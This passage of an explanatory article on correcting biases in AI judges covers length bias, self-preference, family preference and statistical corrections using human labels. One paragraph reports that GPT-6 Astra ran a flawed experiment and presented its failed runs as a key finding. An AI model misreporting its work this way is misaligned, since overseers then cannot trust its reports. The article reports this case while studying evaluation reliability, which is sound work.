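Zero errors in 6,000 decisions is consistent with a true error rate of up to 6 percent. The 100 decisions about each set of answers are not independent, so the calculation counts each set once, which gives zero errors in 60.

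The gate is much better at avoiding harm than at finding improvements. Where the correction would have helped, recall was 0.61 without it and 0.85 with it. With 40 labels, the gate raised recall to 0.76, achieving about 60 percent of the possible gain.

Labels from a strong judge cost about 14 cents for 40 pairs, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons for one set. If the evaluator reuses the decision about whether to correct for length across 100 sets, the labels add only a tenth to the cost. Reusing the decision is safe only if the relationship between length and quality stays the same. A decision based on short factual answers could be wrong for summaries. If the strong judge also overrates elaboration, its labels could make a bad ranking look accurate.

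### Good answers that are long for a reason

The gate applies the correction to a whole set or not at all, so a good long answer can still lose credit it deserves. Suppose answer C in the earlier example includes a useful explanation and has a true quality of 3.5, while D is padded and has a true quality of 1.5. The judge scores them 3.5 and 2.5. A correction of 1.0 fixes D's score but lowers C's to 2.5, below A's 3.0. The correction therefore puts the wrong answer first, although the original scores ranked all four answers correctly.

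The developer whose model wrote C is in the same position as an insurer that codes honestly but whose payments are still reduced by Medicare's flat cut. The length correction spares brief answers, but it can't distinguish C's explanation from D's padding. Trusted labels probably wouldn't help C either, because 30 answers form 435 possible pairs, and labels on 40 randomly chosen pairs would include the comparison between A and C only about 9 percent of the time.

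Judges can sometimes tell when extra length is useful. Soumik also gave the five judges 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was cut off partway through. They chose the complete answer 88 to 100 percent of the time. A correction that subtracts credit for length would also remove part of the complete answer's advantage.

Fein and colleagues tested length bias on school mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of its length. For an essay or a medical explanation, somebody has to decide whether the extra detail is useful. A person can judge this by comparing A and C directly, but that means doing a case-level audit.

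### A judge that underrates long reasoning steps

Some AI judges score long passages too low. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's ratings of 594,690 steps in solutions to mathematics problems, each rated sound or unsound, with human labels. People rated 92.1 percent of the steps between 200 and 500 characters long as sound, much the same as for shorter steps. GPT-5-mini rated only 62.2 percent of them as sound, about 30 percentage points below the human rate. For shorter steps, it was 7 to 10 points below.

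Length may not be the main cause, because long steps tend to come late in a solution and GPT-5-mini became stricter as solutions went on. GPT-5-mini's error also varied by type of step. In the table, a positive number means it passed too many steps.

| Type of step | Error in the first fifth of a solution (points) | Error in the last fifth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the problem | +2.6 | −12.0 |
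| Computation | −2.5 | −34.4 |
| Inference | −7.3 | −27.9 |
| Verification | +13.7 | −30.2 |
| Choosing a strategy | +3.5 | −14.7 |
| Restatement | +9.7 | −43.9 |

Making GPT-5-mini more lenient everywhere would correct its average but make its judgments of early verification steps, which it already passes too often, even less accurate. A correction for length alone would miss most of the problem, since only 3 percent of steps are longer than 200 characters.

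LUCID instead has the judge grade steps again. Experts label 1,000 steps, and a program calculates how far the judge's ratings differ from theirs, overall and by step type and position. The program adds a plain-language summary of these differences to the judge's instructions, for example that the judge underrates computation steps by 14.8 points. The judge then rereads and regrades steps the experts didn't label.

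Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared this with a blanket shift, which matches the overall human rate by changing enough ratings from unsound to sound, without rereading anything. The test had 1,000 steps, 84 of them unsound.

| Method | Accuracy | Unsound steps found |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 79.0% | 18 of 84 |
| Blanket shift | 84.6% | 7 of 84 |
| LUCID | 85.7% | 17 of 84 |
| Rating every step sound | 91.6% | 0 of 84 |

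The blanket shift corrected the average but discarded more than half of the judge's correct detections. LUCID reduced the gap between the judge's average and the human average from 7.8 points to 0.9 and cut the number of sound steps the judge rejected from 144 to 76, while losing only one correct detection.

LUCID made GPT-5-mini less strict but hardly any better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, accuracy rose only from 57.1 to 58.3 percent. Telling the judge only its overall error worked about as well as giving it the detailed breakdown of errors. In a separate test on the later halves of solutions, the judge was still about 8.5 points too strict after regrading.

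Like the gate, LUCID includes checks against unnecessary corrections. It keeps the original ratings if the judge's average error is too small to distinguish from chance, and it restores them if regrading doesn't reduce the error on a new labeled sample. In a test on web-browsing tasks, the first check prevented regrading that would have increased the average error from 0.4 to 38.6 points.

Regrading 1,000 steps cost 30 cents, but the expert labels cost $500. The final check needs another 100 to 500 labels, which would add $50 to $250 at the same price per label.

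## Correcting AI judges that favour their own answers

An AI judge can also give an answer too much credit because the judge itself, or a related model, wrote it. A judge that often chooses its own answers isn't necessarily biased, though, because those answers may be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had the reasoning model QwQ-32B compare its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. QwQ chose its own 93.0 percent of the time. Three other AI judges, voting as a panel, chose QwQ's answers 92.4 percent of the time, and even Llama chose them 87.6 percent of the time, so QwQ's high rate mostly reflected better answers.

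### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, divide a judge's error into two parts. Unearned credit is the share of all comparisons in which the judge chooses its own answer although the other answer is better. Unrecognized merit is the share in which the judge rejects its own answer although that answer is better. The first raises the judge's score for itself and the second lowers it:

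net bias = (1 − *a*) · *u* − *a* · (1 − *r*)

Here *a* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. The judge chooses its own answer at rate *r* when that answer is better and at rate *u* when it is worse.

In the invented example below, two judges each compare their own answers with a rival's 100 times, and both choose themselves 70 times.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
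| Own answer is better | 70 | 30 |
| Chooses its own better answer | 66 | 28 |
| Chooses its own worse answer (unearned credit) | 4 | 42 |
| Rejects its own better answer (unrecognized merit) | 4 | 2 |
| Total wins it gives itself | 70 | 70 |
| Net bias | 0 | +40 |
| Wins after a flat discount of 28.6% | 50 | 50 |
| Error after the discount | −20 | +20 |

Judge A and Judge B each choose their own answer 70 times. Judge A is right in 66 of those cases and Judge B in 28. Counting the wins they wrongly give to other answers, Judge A should have 70 wins and Judge B should have 30. Cutting both judges' wins by 28.6 percent (40/140) corrects the combined total from 140 to 100, but it leaves each judge with 50 wins, which is 20 too few for Judge A and 20 too many for Judge B.

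A judge can have a net bias of zero and still be inaccurate. If a judge's own answer is better half the time and the judge chooses by flipping a coin, its unearned credit (choosing its own answer when it is worse) and unrecognized merit (rejecting its own answer when it is better) are both 25 percent and cancel out. The average win rate is then correct, but half of the individual verdicts are wrong, which is a problem for a developer who trains a model on them.

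### Comparing a judge with reference judges

Chen and colleagues introduced the DBG score, which estimates the net bias. It is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a group of reference judges gives the same answers. The reference judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the tests used 500 prompts from each of three collections. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders.

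Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers. In comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, it chose its own answers 52.3 percent of the time, while the reference judges chose them 54.5 percent of the time. Without the reference, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly, because Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time. Small models did much worse. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

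The reference judges can be wrong too. On 100 prompts, they gave one model a win rate of 66 percent and people gave it 63 percent, but the judges and people agreed on only 74 of the individual verdicts. With those win rates, they would have agreed on about 54 by chance. The reference judges are therefore better at estimating an average than at deciding a particular case, and a DBG score as small as QwQ's 0.6 points is too close to zero to count as bias.

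### How much self-preference is only uncertainty

A judge that can't answer a hard question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. If it guesses, it will often choose its own wrong answer even if it has no bias toward its own answers.

Roytburg and colleagues tested for self-preference by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, then having the judge compare the substitute with the same rival answer. If a judge chooses its own inferior answers 60 percent of the time and another model's inferior answers 50 percent of the time, only the 10-point difference counts as self-preference.

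They applied the test to 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, reproducing four earlier studies. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference those studies would have reported. The paper's abstract is ambiguous about this figure, but according to its conclusion, only 10.4 percent of the measured bias exceeds the baseline. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

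The table shows how misleading the uncorrected rate can be. The code tasks come from a programming benchmark, and the knowledge questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Judge | Task | Chance of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Code | 50.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Code | 25.8% | +10.3 |
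| Qwen2.5 72B | Knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 |

On code, the 3B model chose its own bad answers about twice as often as the 72B model chose its own, but the 3B model was just as likely to choose other bad answers. Of the 11 judges, the 72B model favoured its own bad answers over other bad answers the most. An evaluator who corrected judges by how often they chose their own bad answers would have penalized the 3B model instead of the 72B model.

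The larger models in the table favor themselves more, whereas Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger models. Both results can be right, because strong models write the worse answer less often. If a judge's answer is worse in only a tenth of comparisons, a 19-point excess in those cases adds about 2 points to its overall win rate.

The 10.4 percent figure could be too low, because a substitute answer from the judge's own family may benefit from family preference, which the test would then subtract along with the guessing. Roytburg and colleagues did get consistent results when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so differences in quality are unlikely to explain the results.

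Even if most of the unearned credit comes from guessing, the scores are still wrong. Guessing pulls every win rate toward 50 percent, which raises the scores of weak models and lowers those of strong ones. Hiding who wrote an answer would not help with this, but a more capable judge would.

A model may also overrate its own work because it fails to detect the flaws. Current models still produce flawed work on realistic tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

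*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a flawed experiment from an earlier round of the tests. GPT-6 Astra ran it with a token limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge that misses such a flaw in its own work may also miss it in another model's work. Asking it to rate both its own work and another model's work with the same flaw would help show whether it favours itself.

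### Judges that underrate their own answers

Many AI judges disfavor their own answers, whereas a flat discount assumes that they favor them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers to 100 chatbot prompts. Two other AI models had scored the answers in each pair within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Yang and colleagues measured how often a judge chose its own answer whichever answer was shown first, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

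Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

Self-preference averages less than 2 points across all 20 judges. A flat discount of that size would leave LongCat with a bias of about 29 points and lower Claude's score for itself even further.

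The exact figures depend on the two models that decided which answers were equal. If they overrated Claude's answers, for example, Claude would have been right to prefer its rivals'. The two models agreed with human experts on whether answers were equal in 79.8 percent of deliberately difficult cases. A judge with a self-preference score near zero can also be a poor judge. Llama 3.2 3B had no measurable self-preference, but it chose its own answer in both orders less than 1 percent of the time, which suggests that it mostly chose based on the order of presentation.

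### The effect of "self" and "other" labels

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, with no indication of which model had made each one.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, a gap of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

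This is only weak evidence about ordinary chatbot answers, because a list of story elements contains few clues to its author. A judge might recognize its own prose more easily.

In a second experiment, the judges rated selections labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model," whether or not the label was true. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher with the "self" label, and the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges rated "self" above "other," but Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores for selections labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered scores for those labeled as another model's.

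The effect was smaller and less consistent for research proposals. The "self" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 on a ten-point scale, but it lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12. Evaluators can easily leave out such labels when they compare finished answers. Leaving them out is harder when a model reviews and revises its own draft, because the instructions often identify whose work it is.

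### Family preference in judge panels

Even if no judge rates its own answers, related models can favor each other. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this with four families of open models. Judges from every family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts.

Awuni and colleagues measured this bias by comparing how different judges rated the same family's answers. A more obvious measure is how much more often a judge chooses its own family's answers than other families' answers. That measure gave Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi a bias of −0.4, mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

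| Family of the answers | Win rate from its own family's judge | Average win rate from the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The average difference was 6.7 points. Controlling for answer length and quality barely changed it, and human ratings of quality didn't explain it either.

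Judges may favour their own family's answers partly because the wording is familiar. Tokens in those answers were about twice as predictable to the judges as tokens in other families' answers. Adding predictability to the regression reduced the family effect by 61 percent. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a judge may have good reasons to rate the same answers highly. If familiarity is a cause, a developer could raise a model's scores by training it to write like a popular judge, and a rule based on family names would miss this.

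The 6.7-point average also includes many unstable verdicts. In 55.4 percent of cases, a judge chose a different winner when the order of the answers changed, and the analysis counted these cases as ties. Among the stable verdicts alone, the difference was 21.1 points. That figure isn't a corrected estimate, because some judges contributed many more stable verdicts than others.

### Comparing the remedies

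| Remedy | Evidence in these studies |
|---|---|
| Flat discount | Not tested |
| Barring self-judging | Tested, but family preference remains |
| Mixed panel | Effect on verdicts measured, gain in accuracy not tested |
| Family term in a regression | Used to measure bias, not to correct scores |
| Retraining the judge | Tested on pairs of models |
| Checking disputed wins | Not tested |

Barring models from judging their own answers takes little effort and removes any bias they have toward those answers. But if the replacement judge is also inaccurate on the hard questions, its verdicts on them will be guesses too. A replacement from the same model family also retains some of the original bias.

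A mixed panel can cancel family preference if it is balanced. Suppose each of four judges adds 5 points to its own family's win rate in every matchup. For any one family, its own judge adds 5 points, and each of the other three subtracts an average of 1.7 points because it favors its own family in one of three matchups. The panel's average is then correct. The gap between 5 and −1.7 is the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues measured. A fifth model with no judge on the panel would lose 1.25 points, because every judge would favor its own family in one of that model's four matchups. Balanced panels therefore put a small developer without a judge at a disadvantage.

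The choice of panel can also change which candidate wins. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates reached a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5 percent of comparisons. Family preference does not explain all of these differences, since removing one family's judge from the balanced panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of results. The balanced panel is also no substitute for ground truth, since it matched human consensus on only 57.1 percent of the pairs that people had labeled.

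Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between answer length and AI judges' ratings of verbosity, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

A family term is a covariate correction that an evaluator could subtract whenever the judge and the candidate belong to the same model family. Awuni and colleagues estimated that a shared family adds about 0.30 to the candidate's log-odds of winning, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. Unlike the length coefficient in the Moon test, the term can be estimated from verdicts alone, because judges from other families rate the same answers. But a single term for all families would subtract too much from Llama and too little from Gemma. Some models also belong to more than one family. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B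 is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further.

Chen and colleagues found that retraining two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. This may work partly because the models' answers become more alike. If so, it would do little for a third model trained on other data. Evaluators also can't retrain a judge they can only use through another company's service.

Several tested methods leave the judge unchanged. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in one style, which lowered one small judge's DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Yang and colleagues made judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average, though a reduction of that size would still leave LongCat with about 21 points. In tests by Roytburg and colleagues, asking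 judges to reason before choosing gave inconsistent results and often made Qwen models favor themselves more.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a judge's confidence after training. If a judge is too confident when it chooses a related model's answer, the method lowers that confidence. It can correct several groups of answers at once, and it improved the judge's predictions on benchmarks of human preferences. Like other corrections based on trusted labels, the method requires some cases where the right answer is known.

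In one kind of case-level audit, the evaluator asks an outside judge to review every comparison in which a judge chose its own answer, and checks the ground truth only where the two disagree. Suppose the outside judge is right 80 percent of the time in the example of Judges A and B. It disputes about 16 of A's wins and 39 of B's, and the checks overturn 3 of A's and 34 of B's. A ends with 67 wins and B with 36, much closer to the 70 and 30 they deserve than the 50 each that the flat discount gives them. The evaluator has to check about 56 of the 200 comparisons. A still ends about 3 wins short because the audit doesn't review comparisons in which A wrongly rejected its own answer.

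The result depends on the outside judge making different mistakes from B. If it can only guess on the 42 questions where B wrongly chose itself, it disputes 21 of them and B keeps 49 wins, barely fewer than under the flat discount. For code, the evaluator can avoid this problem by running tests on every answer. For essays, people would have to review some of the undisputed wins too.

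## Using human-checked samples to correct AI judges

When people check a sample of an AI judge's verdicts, an evaluator can use the results to estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust the average score it gives, much as Medicare's auditors extrapolate from sampled members to a whole contract. The evaluator can instead use the results to look for individual wrong verdicts and reverse them.

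In the invented example below, a judge marks 1,000 of a chatbot's answers as correct or wrong.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The judge's verdicts put the chatbot's accuracy at 60 percent, but the true figure is 50 percent. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct this figure without knowing which 200 verdicts are wrong. The corrected figure is enough to report the chatbot's accuracy, but the 200 individual verdicts are still wrong.

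### Correcting the average with two error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It needs the judge's sensitivity, *q₁*, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, *q₀*, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is *θ*, the judge accepts *q₁* of the correct answers and 1 − *q₀* of the wrong ones, so the accuracy it reports is:

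*p* = *q₁θ* + (1 − *q₀*)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* + *q₀* − 1) / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)

In the example, *q₁* is 0.9 and *q₀* is 0.7, so a reported 60 percent becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent.

The same judge can also score a model too low. When the model's true accuracy is 75 percent, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out and it reports 75 percent. When the true accuracy is 95 percent, the judge reports only 87 percent, because nearly all the answers are correct and its errors are mostly mistaken rejections. A flat cut would lower that score further, whereas the formula raises it to 95 percent.

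### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

The evaluator has to estimate the two rates from human labels, which makes the corrected score less certain. The table applies the variance formula from Lee and colleagues to the example, without their small-sample adjustments. The 200 labels in the third and fourth rows cover 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
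| Judge alone, uncorrected, 1,000 answers | 57–63% |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 45–55% |
| Corrected, error rates estimated from 200 labels | 40–60% |
| The same, with unlimited judged answers | 41–59% |
| 200 random answers graded by people, no judge | 43–57% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the true value. Having the judge grade more answers barely helps once the error rates are the main source of uncertainty. The evaluator would have done better to use only the 200 human labels.

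Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be to beat human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85 percent of the time, and more often when the true accuracy is far from 50 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval data.

They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. In that example, the judge accepts 30 percent of all answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, so the corrected score is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. At a true accuracy of 50 percent, the same judge would need about 640 labels for a 10-point interval, compared with 384 if people graded the answers directly.

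The correction is more attractive when an evaluator can reuse the human labels. If the judge's error rates stay the same, one set of labels can correct its scores on many later batches, even if the share of correct answers changes.

### Using the same error rates for every model

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. It may accept more of a model's wrong answers if that model writes confidently or comes from the judge's own model family. In the next example, the judge accepts 90 percent of each model's correct answers but a larger share of Model B's wrong answers.

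| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Share of wrong answers the judge accepts | 20% | 40% |
| Reported accuracy | 55% | 65% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 42% | 58% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 50% | 50% |

The shared correction gets the average right but increases Model B's undeserved lead from 10 points to 17. Like a flat cut, it overcorrects the model that gained less from the judge's errors and leaves the ranking unchanged.

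Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by correcting each of six chatbots' scores with labels from that chatbot's own comparisons. The correction reduced the average bias for all six, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank models of similar quality. Even matching this result would require separate labels for each new model.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average score without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The judge grades every answer and people check a random sample. The evaluator then takes the average difference between the judge's and the people's grades on that sample and subtracts it from the judge's overall average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that both sources are useful because the human-checked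 set alone gives a noisy estimate and the judge's verdicts alone give a biased one.

Suppose an AI judge grades 10,000 answers and accepts 60 percent. People then check 200 of the answers, chosen at random. The judge accepted 120 of these, but people accept only 100, so the judge's measured bias is 10 percentage points. Subtracting this bias from 60 percent gives a corrected acceptance rate of 50 percent.

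The method reduces the effect of an unlucky sample. If the 200 answers happen to be unusually good, both the judge and the human checkers accept more of them, so the difference between their acceptance rates changes less than either rate does. In this example, the 95 percent interval is 50 percent plus or minus 6.1 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 human labels alone. Without a judge, it would take about 257 human labels to get the same interval.

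A later version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts receive. The best weight here is 0.625, which narrows the interval to plus or minus 5.5 points and gives the 200 labels the precision of about 316. A poor judge would receive a weight near zero and do little harm. But the weight is hard to estimate with very few labels.

These gains depend on drawing the sample from the answers being scored. If the evaluator had measured the judge's bias on a set with 75 percent correct answers, the two kinds of error would have canceled, and the evaluator would have found no bias and left the 60 percent score unchanged. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, while the correction based on sensitivity and specificity remained accurate. That correction is therefore safer with old labels, but prediction-powered inference is the better choice with a fresh random sample.

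### When direct checking needs fewer labels

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared direct checking with the two-rate correction. Eight models each judged the other seven models' answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. The benchmarks' answer keys stood in for human labels.

On the text benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it did so in none. The largest reduction compared with direct checking was 31 percent, when GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B.

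A judge can agree with the answer key most of the time and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it took four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answers about 81 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right almost as often. A judge's usefulness depends on how much more often it accepts correct answers than wrong ones.

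The cost of running the judge can also cancel the savings. For the six successful pairs, using the judge is cheaper overall only if a human label costs more than $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 respectively. Experts in the LUCID test cost 50 cents per label, and at that price only two of the pairs would save money.

The comparison favors the judge in one respect, because it leaves out the effort of finding enough correct and wrong answers to label. But we can conclude little from it about prediction-powered inference, which can use the same judge more efficiently.

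Evaluators can also improve direct checking without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model said it was, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, versus roughly 2.8 for a simple random sample. Sampling the same number of answers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because it used too many labels on small groups. The model's stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, since the evaluator uses it only to form the groups.

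### Choosing what to check without biasing the estimate

An evaluator can get by with fewer human labels by checking hard answers more often, but averaging the results without adjustment would make the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are hard and half of those are correct, while 90 percent of the 800 easy answers are correct. The true accuracy is 82 percent. If people check half of the hard answers and a tenth of the easy ones, they will find about 122 correct answers among 180, or 68 percent.

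The solution is to choose answers at random with known probabilities and weight each label by the inverse of the answer's chance of being chosen. Each checked hard answer then counts twice and each easy one ten times. The 50 correct hard answers and 72 correct easy ones represent 100 + 720 = 820 correct answers, so the estimate matches the true 82 percent.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates each case's probability of human review as labels arrive. The method learns where human labels are hardest to predict and sends more of those cases to people, but every case keeps some chance of review. The estimate is valid even if the AI judges are badly biased, because it relies on the random selection, not the judges' accuracy.

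The intervals remained reliable in simulations where the judges all scored too high, where their errors had a correlation of 0.82, and where they all failed on the same 8 percent of cases.

With this method, an evaluator can also watch the results and stop once the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary interval used this way would miss the true value too often. The table shows how many labels each method needed in the main simulation for an interval 10 points wide.

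| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' adaptive method | 620 |
| Three earlier adaptive methods | 734, 781 and 1,121 |
| Prediction-powered inference with uniform checking | 880 |

On Chatbot Arena data, the new method needed about 870 labels and the best alternative about 1,100, a saving of 21 percent.

Being able to stop at any time makes the interval wider. After 10,000 simulated cases, of which people checked about 2,000, the interval was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 points for an evaluator who fixed the sample size in advance. The advantage over other methods was also smaller with a fixed sample, where the interval was 4 to 6 percent narrower than the best alternative's. An evaluator who can't stop early may therefore prefer a simpler method.

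In the simulation, checking the cases on which several AI judges disagreed required markedly more human labels than checking cases uniformly at random. Checking cases where the judges' average uncertainty was high worked about as well as uniform checking. Judges can agree on a case that people find difficult, so their disagreement is a poor guide to where human labels are most useful.

Correction is also more complicated when a leaderboard uses earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings built this way.

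### Measuring errors in each subgroup

An audit that checks only accepted answers will miss any correct answers the judge rejected. In the first example, checking all 600 accepted answers would reveal 150 wrong ones and lower the score from 60 to 45 percent. That is 5 points too low, because 50 of the 400 rejected answers were correct.

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) found a more damaging case in economic research. A language model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. The model rarely labeled a job remote when it wasn't, so an ordinary check of the postings labeled remote would have found few errors. But the model missed 55 percent of remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8 percent more than those it found. As a result, the estimated pay gap was nearly 40 percent too small.

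Farahat's audit divides the postings into groups and checks both flagged and unflagged ones in each. For an AI judge, this would mean checking accepted and rejected answers separately for each model, and perhaps for each type of question. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the type of question can matter. A small Mistral model agreed with people on 59 percent of comparisons for one type of question and 38 percent for another, which is worse than chance.

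Collecting 200 labels for each combination of ten models and six types of question would require 12,000 labels. A sample used to estimate one overall average only has to include each group in the right proportion, but a fair comparison between models requires more labels because each model needs a reasonably precise estimate.

### Correcting verdicts that nobody has checked

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to predict which unchecked verdicts are wrong. It represents each pair of answers as a list of numbers taken from a reward model. It learns from human-checked pairs which verdicts people are likely to agree with, applies this to similar pairs, and sends some of the uncertain ones to people to check. It then reverses the verdicts that people would probably reject.

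The table shows results on coding questions. The alternatives are four standard machine-learning methods that received far more labels.

| | GPT-5.4 as judge | Qwen2.5 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,949 | 8,884 |
| Original agreement with people | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Agreement after AURA | 67.2% | 77.7% |
| Human labels used by AURA | about 101 | about 279 |
| Best alternative | 63.2% | 59.2% |
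| Human labels used by each alternative | 590 | 1,777 |

For GPT-5.4, the improvement amounts to about 97 more verdicts that match people's. Checking 101 verdicts at random would have found only about 36 errors, so much of the gain probably came from verdicts nobody reviewed. Still, almost a third of the final verdicts disagreed with people's. Qwen's gain was larger, but its results varied by almost 10 points between runs.

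AURA's method of choosing which pairs to check contributed little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA raised agreement by 3.3 points using this method and by 2.8 points when it chose pairs at random. The step that spreads evidence from checked pairs to similar ones mattered far more. Without it, AURA reversed more than 2,000 verdicts and agreement fell at least 10 points below the original.

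The earlier method by Zhang, Ding and colleagues also reverses unchecked verdicts, and its results show that such corrections can harm one subgroup while helping others. It raised the Mistral judge's agreement on every type of question. But it lowered the agreement of Llemma, a model trained for mathematics, from 64 to 52 percent on mathematics questions, where Llemma had done best before the correction. The drop was measured on only 172 comparisons, so its exact size is uncertain.

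Unlike prediction-powered inference, these methods don't guarantee a correct average. An evaluator can set aside a random sample of human labels to test whether the new verdicts are better, much like the trusted-label gate for length corrections. The pairs AURA selects for review can't serve this purpose on their own, because AURA favors uncertain pairs.

### Errors in human labels

All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct, but people make mistakes too. If reviewers accept 95 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 50 percent will score 52.5 percent. The extra 2.5 points are small compared with the sampling uncertainty from 200 labels, but with 20,000 labels they would be the main source of error.

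Choi and colleagues show that the two-rate formula can correct human reviewers' scores as well as AI judges' scores. In this example, (0.525 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) gives 50 percent again. The evaluator first has to measure the reviewers' error rates, for example by having experts settle a sample of cases. If each answer has only one label and the reviewers' error rates are unknown, the evaluator can't determine the true accuracy.

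Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the judge. If both give too much credit to polished but wrong answers, the judge will appear more accurate than it is. Choi and colleagues can recover the judge's true error rates from imperfect labels only by assuming that human and AI mistakes are unrelated.

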